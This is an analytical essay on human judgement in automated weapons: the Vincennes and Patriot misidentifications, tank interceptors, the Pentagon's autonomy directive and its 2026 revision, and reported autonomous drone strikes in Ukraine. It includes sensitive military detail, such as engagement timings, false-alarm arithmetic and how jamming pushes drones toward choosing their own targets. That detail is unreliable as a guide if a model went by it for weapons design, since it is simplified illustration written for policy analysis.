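Flight 655 sent a civilian IFF code throughout. The operator who reported an F-14 had seen a military code on a separate display. He had left that display's receiver pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. This reply from the wrong aircraft misled the crew, as a missing reply had in Kuwait. The operator had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

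The crew broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. Some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have no reason to answer them. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian frequency. The crew took his silence as a sign of hostility, as the soldiers at Iraqi checkpoints did with drivers who didn't respond.

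Then a petty officer relaying information about aircraft began calling out that the target was descending. Three others believed the same. The consoles of both the petty officer and the officer advising the captain on air threats would have shown a steady climb. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have exposed the error. The adviser said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time.

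One supervisor later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

### Why the crew believed in a descent

Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The Vincennes crew had reason to expect one because intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. They also remembered the USS Stark, whose crew had failed to notice an Iraqi attack off Bahrain the year before, and this made a false alarm more likely.

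Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought someone might also have mistaken the shrinking distance for a falling altitude. Ding prefers explanations like this one, based on overload and poor displays. In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in combat had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

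A third explanation concerns track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. Aegis may then have automatically replaced this with 4131, the number assigned by a nearby frigate, the USS Sides. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 could therefore have received the Navy aircraft's altitude.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but that does not establish what happened with 4474. His timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and getting data on an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was at 11,900 feet, higher than the airliner was then, so this reading alone would not have suggested a descent. If later readings misled the crew, the software contributed to the error even though it had recorded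 the airliner's altitude correctly.

At first the Pentagon gave the public the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, said that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. Crist wanted to send the air-threat adviser a private letter of censure, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

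The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Carlucci and Crowe also said that Iran bore a heavy responsibility, in Crowe's view partly because it let an airliner fly into a gunfight. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*.

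### Recent misidentifications

In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, during Iranian attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, not the ground battery that CENTCOM's wording suggests.

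TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a more detailed account that one fighter had launched three missiles, but could not confirm it. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* reported that neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed which weapon was involved. There is good documentation of the losses but not of their cause. New Lines Magazine uses the case as a warning about AI, but if a pilot misidentified the jets, the case is better evidence of how hard it is to identify aircraft in a crowded sky.

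### What a veto is worth

A veto helps only if the crew know something the system has not already taken into account. Otherwise they cannot tell wrong shots from correct ones. Vetoing half of Patriot's 11 engagements at random would, on average, have saved one friendly aircraft and let four or five incoming missiles through.

With a full picture of the airspace, a crew might instead veto 90% of wrong shots and 5% of correct ones, to use invented figures. Correct shots would then be 9.5 times as likely as wrong ones to go ahead (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10). A working link between the Patriot crew and headquarters would probably have done more to protect the Tornado's crew than a second button.

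Extra seconds help only if they bring new evidence or somebody uses them to check. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because the computer would have reclassified it. Rogers waited while the airliner closed from 20 miles to 10. Its recorded altitude rose by nearly 3,000 feet in that time, but his crew told him it was descending. He could not wait indefinitely. At the airliner's speed, an F-14 would have needed about 75 more seconds to come within the two miles required for ordinary bombs, but Rogers believed it might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

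Correct altitude data might not have been enough to save the airliner. Crowe doubted it would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But Crist thought the final report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone.

More trust in the computer might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado. A crew cannot know in advance which source of information is wrong, so they need at least two and have to compare them. Four people on the Vincennes believed the airliner was descending, but Crowe was not sure they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain of the Sides, using his own ship's information, judged the same aircraft harmless, and two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims.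 The published timeline includes no message passing these judgements to Rogers.

Checking also requires attention, and experiments with gunners suggest that people with several jobs have little to spare. Patriot crews also have long, empty watches. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootings, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for that minute and then intervene reliably. CSET compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and found that organisations also differ in how they use such equipment.

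Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that where and when people exercise judgement matters more than whether they approve every shot, and that a rigid rule requiring such approval could lead to deaths. The Patriot shootdowns partly support this. In the days before the Tornado's loss, commanders could have narrowed the missile criteria, set safe corridors or forbidden a battery without communications to fire at anything but ballistic missiles. They would have had more time to think than the crew, who had a minute. But the F/A-18 was shot down under a rule that had moved the human decision to an earlier step, because the person giving the order did not realise or remember what would follow. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to check each shot, but the crews in 2003 faced only nine missiles in 30 days.

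## Tank self-protection systems and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

An active protection system detects an incoming rocket or missile, predicts its path and tries to stop it before it hits the vehicle. A tank crew under rocket fire has about half a second to respond, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute to veto a shot, so armies let the system fire on its own. One well-known system is Trophy, which the Israeli company Rafael developed for Israel's Merkava tanks. The US Army has also fitted it to some of its Abrams tanks. Once the crew has switched it on, Trophy selects targets and fires without further human action. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but it attracts much less opposition than other autonomous weapons do.

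### Half a second

Trophy's radar panels cover every side of the tank and measure the distance, direction and speed of approaching objects. If a computer calculates that an object will hit, a launcher turns towards it and fires a burst of metal into its path. Engineers call this a hard kill. A soft kill confuses a missile's guidance or hides the vehicle behind smoke. Troisio, Bodrucki and colleagues, in *S&T Advancements in Threat Detection*, describe US Army work on combining the two, partly because a hard-kill system can run out of rounds. But jamming can't divert an unguided rocket, so a tank in a city still needs a hard-kill system.

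The table shows how long different threats take to arrive, using round figures for their speeds.

| Threat | Speed | Starting distance | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket from across a street | 300 m/s | 50 m | 0.17 seconds |
| Rocket from down the road | 300 m/s | 150 m | 0.5 seconds |
| Guided anti-tank missile | 250 m/s | 2,500 m | 10 seconds |
| Small drone | 20 m/s | 6,000 m | 5 minutes |

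Suppose the burst has to meet the rocket 15 metres from the tank. A rocket fired from 150 metres away reaches that point in 0.45 seconds. If the radar and computer take 0.1 seconds to establish its path, 0.35 seconds remain. A person needs about 0.25 seconds just to press a button when a light comes on, which leaves about 0.1 seconds for the launcher to turn and fire. The gunner would have no time to examine the evidence and would have to press the button for every light. Such a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would delay the shot without making it any more likely to be right.

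### Keeping out false alarms

The computer can reject most harmless objects by their speed. Birds, cars and thrown stones do not travel at 300 metres a second. It can then reject fast objects that will miss, using the angle between an object's course and the straight line to the tank:

closest approach = distance × sine of the angle.

A rocket 150 metres away whose course is two degrees off the line to the tank's centre will pass about five metres from the centre, so it may miss. An error of one degree in measuring the course shifts the predicted impact by 2.6 metres at 150 metres, but by only 1.3 metres at 75 metres. Waiting until the rocket is 75 metres away therefore improves the prediction, but it uses up half of the time available.

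Narrow criteria can overcome a very low base rate. Suppose the radar tracks 100,000 harmless objects and one rocket in a day. If ten of the harmless objects, mostly bullets and shell fragments, are in the right speed range, and one of those ten is also on course to hit the tank, the system fires twice, once at that object and once at the rocket. A classifier with a false-alarm probability of 5%, like Cazares's cargo scanner, would fire at about 5,000 of the harmless objects. The interceptor does better because very few harmless objects move like a rocket, whereas most harmless cars look and move like a car bomb.

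A second kind of sensor can provide more independent evidence. Troisio and colleagues describe cameras that detect the flash of a launch from several kilometres away. A glint of sunlight might resemble that flash, but it would not produce a radar track moving at 300 metres a second. Infrared cameras have a long range but pick up a lot of background clutter, which can cause false alarms. Comparing images at two infrared wavelengths removes much of this clutter. The Army had already put one such sensor on Apache helicopters, but the view from a ground vehicle contains far more clutter, so engineers had to collect new data to retrain the software.

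Small drones are harder to classify. If engineers lower the system's minimum speed to include them, it also picks up birds and friendly drones. NCMS, an American manufacturing consortium, describes a vehicle radar kit that uses a drone's height, speed and movement to score the threat from 1 to 4, and alerts the operator. Its radars can detect a small drone 6 to 7 kilometres away. The developers called a two-week test in Michigan very successful but did not publish detection or false-alarm rates alongside that claim. Human confirmation is more useful for drones than for rockets because a drone's behaviour is weaker evidence of an attack than a rocket's speed, and the crew may have minutes to look at the drone through a camera.

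### What tests can show

Testers can measure how often an interceptor stops a rocket more easily than how often it fires at nothing, but a small trial leaves a lot of doubt about even the first rate. If a system destroys all 20 rockets in a test, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Results from 150 metres are also weak evidence of how the system would perform in an ambush from across a street. With the same allowances as before, the launcher has less than two hundredths of a second to respond to a rocket fired from 50 metres away.

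Testers need about 3,000 hours without a false firing to show with 95% confidence that a system fires wrongly less than once in 1,000 hours. Those hours would have to include traffic, gunfire and friendly rockets passing overhead, since an empty test range contains few of the things that might cause a false detection. An enemy might also learn to trigger false firings to use up the tank's few rounds before the real attack.

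The interceptor can also hurt people when it works as designed. Fragments that miss the rocket keep going, and the rocket's warhead may explode near the tank. Infantry often walk beside tanks in towns to protect them, and civilians may be in nearby doorways. Suppose, for illustration, that each firing has a 2% chance of killing a bystander and each rocket that gets through has a 30% chance of killing someone in the crew. Intercepting a real rocket then reduces expected deaths, but a false alarm exposes bystanders to the 2% risk without protecting anyone. If all lives count equally, 14 false firings for every real rocket would cancel out the benefit. A commander can lower the risk beforehand by keeping infantry at a distance, or by switching the system off when the street is crowded and the threat is low.

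People accept this autonomy mainly because the target is a munition, so no one has to distinguish civilians from combatants, and destroying the target violates no one's rights. The system also acts over tens of metres, so the effects of its mistakes stay close to the tank. But a system intended to target munitions can still hit something else. Patriot shot down a British Tornado that was coming in to land because its programmers had set such broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile that the aircraft met them.

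### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to guide developers, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

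The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The primer adds that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who switches on an interceptor before entering a hostile town has exercised judgment in this sense.

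The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it requires one. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's 2012 policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It is also absent from the 2023 text. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that people inside the department have shared the misunderstanding. It probably persists because a weapon whose operator selects each target avoids the most demanding review, and people mistake that incentive for a requirement.

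The Pentagon's rule requires testing under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and retest the software after changes to make sure its safety features still work. The services must certify that operators are trained, and displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The display requirement addresses the kind of error that killed Lieutenant White in 2003, when an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without meaning to let them fire.

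The directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate. It requires weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon, and so how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, as an engineer does when setting a detection threshold.

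Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve entry into service. Among other things, the officials must verify before development that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", and before service that lawyers have completed a review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

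Four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

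The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and legal review, and officials should document why it qualifies.

### An interceptor and a turret

Two hypothetical systems show where the senior review would apply. One is mounted on a crewed vehicle and intercepts incoming rockets. The other is a turret with a camera and a machine gun, whose software classifies people as armed or unarmed.

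| System | What the person does | Senior review under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor that shoots at rockets | Switches it on and can switch it off | No |
| Interceptor that also shoots at whoever fired the rocket | Switches it on and can switch it off | Yes, because it targets people |
| Turret that marks people as armed | Selects each person to shoot | No |
| Turret that shoots people marked as armed | Can stop it | Yes, because it targets people |
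| Turret that shoots members of a group the gunner has chosen | Selects the group | Depends on how definite the group is |

The plain interceptor fits the exemption for crewed vehicles, but imperfectly. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A shot is over in half a second, so the crew can't stop it and can only switch the system off before it fires again. The interceptor therefore meets the definition only if the damage from one mistaken burst is acceptable, which depends on who is standing near the tank. Senior reviewers would have to consider those bystanders as non-targets, but they never see the system because it is exempt. Legal reviewers and testers have to identify the risk to bystanders instead.

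A small software change could remove the exemption. A radar that can trace a rocket's path forward to the tank can also trace it back to the launcher. If the vehicle's gun then fired at that spot automatically, the system would be attacking a person. Civilians might be sheltering in the same building as the man with the launcher, and the system could not tell from the rocket's speed whether they were there.

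The turret that shoots by itself needs approval twice, even though a gunner can stop it. Suppose its software misclassifies 2% of armed people and 2% of unarmed people, and it watches a street with five fighters and 995 civilians. It would classify all or nearly all of the fighters and about 20 civilians as armed, so about four out of five people it shot at would be civilians. Reviewers who asked for a realistic base rate ought to reject it for that street. They might approve it for guarding a fenced minefield that nobody enters by accident, but that approval would not cover substantially different surroundings, so a unit would need new approval to move the turret into a town.

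The same turret is exempt from the senior review if the gunner selects each person to be shot. This exemption may be the directive's biggest weakness, because it assumes the gunner judges each target. Experiments with target-recognition aids suggest that a busy gunner may accept many of the software's marks without checking them. In the street example, a gunner who approved every mark would shoot the same 20 civilians as the autonomous turret. The directive's rules on testing and training could reveal this problem, provided testers measure the gunner and software together and include false marks.

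A turret that attacks a chosen group is harder to classify. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" selected by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of target. Just Security discusses whether a drone swarm may hunt for the individual tanks if the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. People scatter more easily than tanks and are harder to tell apart. If a gunner selects four fighters and they run into a market, that selection no longer determines which of the people there the turret should shoot.

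The label also depends on how a force intends to use the weapon, as with Anduril's Altius drone. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. But changes made in the field are hard to police, especially changes to software settings. The US Army separately requires lawyers to review every weapon before units receive it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, which also considers cases where soldiers substantially alter a weapon afterwards.

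Outsiders can't check how the senior review works in practice. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of any waiver. The reports go to congressional committees, so the public may not learn from them how many weapons the reviewers have rejected.

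### The 2026 rewrite

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as the latest. President Trump ordered an update on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also told the government to adopt AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable, and made commanders accountable for its use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before, and argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which leaves the status of targeting software such as Maven unclear.

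Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, questioned the speed of the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing them. An ally might then stop letting American forces use its bases. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, a reasonable question after the department's deep cuts to its wider programme for preventing it.

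Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. Such records would supply the false-alarm counts missing since the Iraqi checkpoints. But the draft also encourages the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and that year's budget request would have cut two-thirds of the funding for the office responsible for realistic testing.

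Pressure to introduce these weapons quickly grew in the autumn. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in November to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo kept legal reviews, which go to the department's general counsel. Slow approval can lead to deaths, but a log of delays covers only the possible harm from not acting. To set a sensible threshold, commanders also need a log of the friendly aircraft, birds and civilian drones that these weapons engage by mistake.

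Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target for starting operations is October 2027. If the command produces weapons as quickly as intended, the working group that supports the senior reviews will have more weapons to examine, or officials will have a stronger reason to design weapons that qualify for the exemptions.

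### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can set limits that the directive does not. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, and a legal battle followed.

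Trump's June memorandum told agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, with waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company may be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that people largely see the termination rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic. (Michael Horowitz, who also ran the experiments on automation bias, oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive at the Pentagon.)

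The government's argument is strongest for a weapon already in use. A tank crew can't rely on an interceptor that its maker might switch off during a war, and elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But a limit that both sides accept before the sale is different from a hidden off switch, because commanders know about it and can buy another product. "Any lawful use" also offers less protection than it may seem to, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and the department can rewrite or waive its own policy. Limits in a contract would survive such changes, which helps explain why both sides cared so much about the wording.

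### Britain's approach

British policy is worded differently but leaves similar room for judgement. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That could mean supervising a system in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A tank interceptor could meet this standard if a commander decides when to activate it and what it may engage. A turret that shoots people would be much harder to justify, though the phrase alone sets no minimum level of involvement.

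Britain also plans to automate more of the work that precedes an attack. Its 2025 defence review proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry could not tell whether the network's users kill more civilians by mistake, even though it could measure how much faster the network finds targets.

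## Zaporizhzhia, July 2026: a drone with no operator link

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone that apparently had no link to any operator flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded at a petrol station, killing three civilians. Ukrainian officials say the drone carried software for choosing what to hit. On their account, the last human judgement about the target came before launch, whereas a tank's interceptor acts alone for half a second, close to the crew that switched it on.

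The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a small drone shaped like a model aeroplane. It hit a wall and exploded short of its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). On 24 August, The New York Times became the first to report the evidence that the drone was autonomous. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

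### What the wreckage showed

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, lists what they reported in *NYT* (2026), its summary of the Times investigation. The table lists each finding with the explanations it does not rule out.

| Finding | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
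|---|---|---|
| Cameras, but no antenna for an operator | Nobody steered the drone by radio | A fixed route, or control through an optical fibre |
| About six drones in the group, none transmitting | Nobody steered the drone by radio | The same |
| A small commercial computer | The drone could process images on board | The computer may only have navigated |
| Stored images of terrain | The drone could stay on course without a pilot | What it would do on arrival |
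| Readable code listing types of target | The software could recognise and attack certain objects | Whether it had selected one on this flight |

The first two findings largely overlap, since a drone without an antenna can't transmit much. The first four would also fit a drone that flew to a fixed point, as many cruise missiles do, without selecting a target itself. The claim that the drone selected its own target therefore rests mainly on the code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian officials and experts.

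Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each one. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from the photographs that it had made the computers, but it denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track resales. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The two summaries differ on where the code came from. Meduza attributes it to a computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whereas The Insider mentions computers only from other drones. If investigators read the code on another drone, they had to assume that the fatal one carried the same software.

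That assumption is reasonable, because the drones were of one type and attacked the same city in waves. Ukrainians had also described similar wreckage before the strike, so they did not invent the explanation to fit these deaths. The evidence that the drone had no pilot is fairly strong. But even if every Ukrainian finding is correct, the code shows only what the drone could do, and nobody has published evidence that it had picked out a tank before it hit the wall. The headline of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, goes further than the published evidence.

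### Who chose what

According to the Ukrainian account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software was to choose the exact target there. As the drone approached, the software would look for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steer the drone into it.

Until recently, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack. An operator picked a target on the video, and the software kept the drone pointed at it. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, described systems in March that could navigate alone and carry on under jamming, but a person still had to choose the target and had at least seen it and whatever was next to it. An operator who programs the drone with a petrol station and a type of object hasn't seen the target or its surroundings as they will be when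 the drone arrives.

The ICRC's concern about target profiles that also fit civilian objects applies here, since propane tanks stand beside petrol stations, cafés and houses. Even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not show whether a tank served an army or whether a student was standing beside it. On those questions, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as did Maven's mark on the van at Barisha. Only the operator's choice of place could protect civilians, and the operator had chosen a petrol station in a city.

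### What kind of failure it was

The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Gizmodo reports in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that it crashed into a wall. All three draw on the same Times investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

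In this version, the immediate failure was in navigation, and a human pilot with poor video might have hit the same wall. The people to blame would include whoever sent an armed drone over a city when it could not reliably avoid buildings, and they would be more to blame if they knew of earlier crashes. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so there may have been many. However, a force that receives no video from its drones learns of few of their crashes.

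The software may instead have mistaken something on the wall for a tank and steered into it. Nothing published supports this, but it is hard to rule out, because the wreckage can look the same whether the drone hit the wall by accident or targeted it. Such a mistake would shift more of the blame to the people who trained, tested and approved the software. They may be hard to identify, since Ukrainian military intelligence has named 20 Russian companies involved in producing Molniyas, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Family Expands*.

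Neither explanation accounts for the drone's destination. If the drone had worked as planned, it would have exploded against a propane tank at a petrol station with people close by, which could easily have killed more than three. A petrol station can become a lawful target if, for example, it fuels military vehicles and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, and in case of doubt must presume that the station is civilian. Meduza gives no Russian explanation for the choice of target. If the station had no military use, the order to attack it was unlawful regardless of how well the software worked.

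Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that blame is elusive because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they reportedly chose a particular petrol station, which they could have looked up on a map, and an artillery officer who shells a petrol station doesn't choose individual victims either. The argument is stronger for a drone that searches a wide area, and in criminal courts, which need proof of intent.

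### The test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian drones may already have killed people without an operator in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a trial that year in which his company sent drones to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". They had no video feed or other connection, and they attacked whatever their software found in a chosen area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said (Niles, *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). The company then sent piloted drones, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial.

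Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) likewise presents it as a manufacturer's claim. This caution is sensible because Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the claim, and Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the incident. Other officials told a news conference that humans make the final decision. The piloted drones could show that two men were dead but probably not what had killed them, because artillery and other drones were also killing people in the area.

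| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Crimea, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the drones | A Ukrainian company, in a reported trial with the military | Russian forces | Ukrainian forces |
| What people chose | An area at the front | A petrol station in a city | Not public |
| What software was to choose | Anything it found there | An object such as a propane tank | The target |
| Reported deaths | At least two soldiers | Three civilians | None by late August |
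| Main evidence | The manufacturer's account | Ukrainian examination of wreckage | A former minister's statement |

Where the drones attack probably explains most of the difference between the victims. If 95 of every 100 people in a strip of the front line are enemy soldiers, a drone that attacks people there at random will hit a soldier 95% of the time, even though it cannot recognise one. The same drone in Zaporizhzhia would nearly always hit a civilian. Even at the front, "everything" includes medics, the few residents who stay, and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, all of whom the laws of war protect.

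Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the Times in July that Ukraine was testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Meduza wrote in August that no deaths from those attacks had been reported. This is weak evidence that nobody died, because Russia controls the territory and an operator with no video can't count the dead. Crimea has towns and petrol stations, so the tests are harmless to civilians only if Ukraine has chosen the locations carefully.

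### How jamming removes the operator

Remotely piloted drones usually depend on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands and another that carries video back. A jammer drowns out a link with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful and nothing blocks either, at the drone

jamming ÷ pilot's signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)².

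When the drone is 20 kilometres from the pilot and 2 kilometres from the jammer, the jammer's noise is 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. At 200 metres from the jammer, it is 10,000 times as strong. Defenders put jammers near what they want to protect, so pilots tend to lose control in the last part of the flight, when they would otherwise confirm the target or turn away.

Locking on to a target that a pilot has already chosen solves this problem for the final approach. It doesn't help when jamming starts several kilometres earlier, because the pilot can't get the drone close enough to choose a target. If software chooses the target, the drone can keep operating despite the jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, gave this explanation days before the petrol station strike. Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI* (2026)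 reports his warning that Russia had begun using AI-equipped Molniyas on a mass scale, and that they could complete attacks under heavy jamming and reach targets far behind the front.

Removing the link has other advantages for the attacker. Many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, and they cannot detect the autonomous Molniya, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). Civilians as well as soldiers therefore lose a warning. The drone's crew is also safer if it can launch and leave instead of staying to steer. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Control Center Goes Down* reports that Ukrainian forces destroyed a Molniya control centre nearly 10 kilometres behind the front line.

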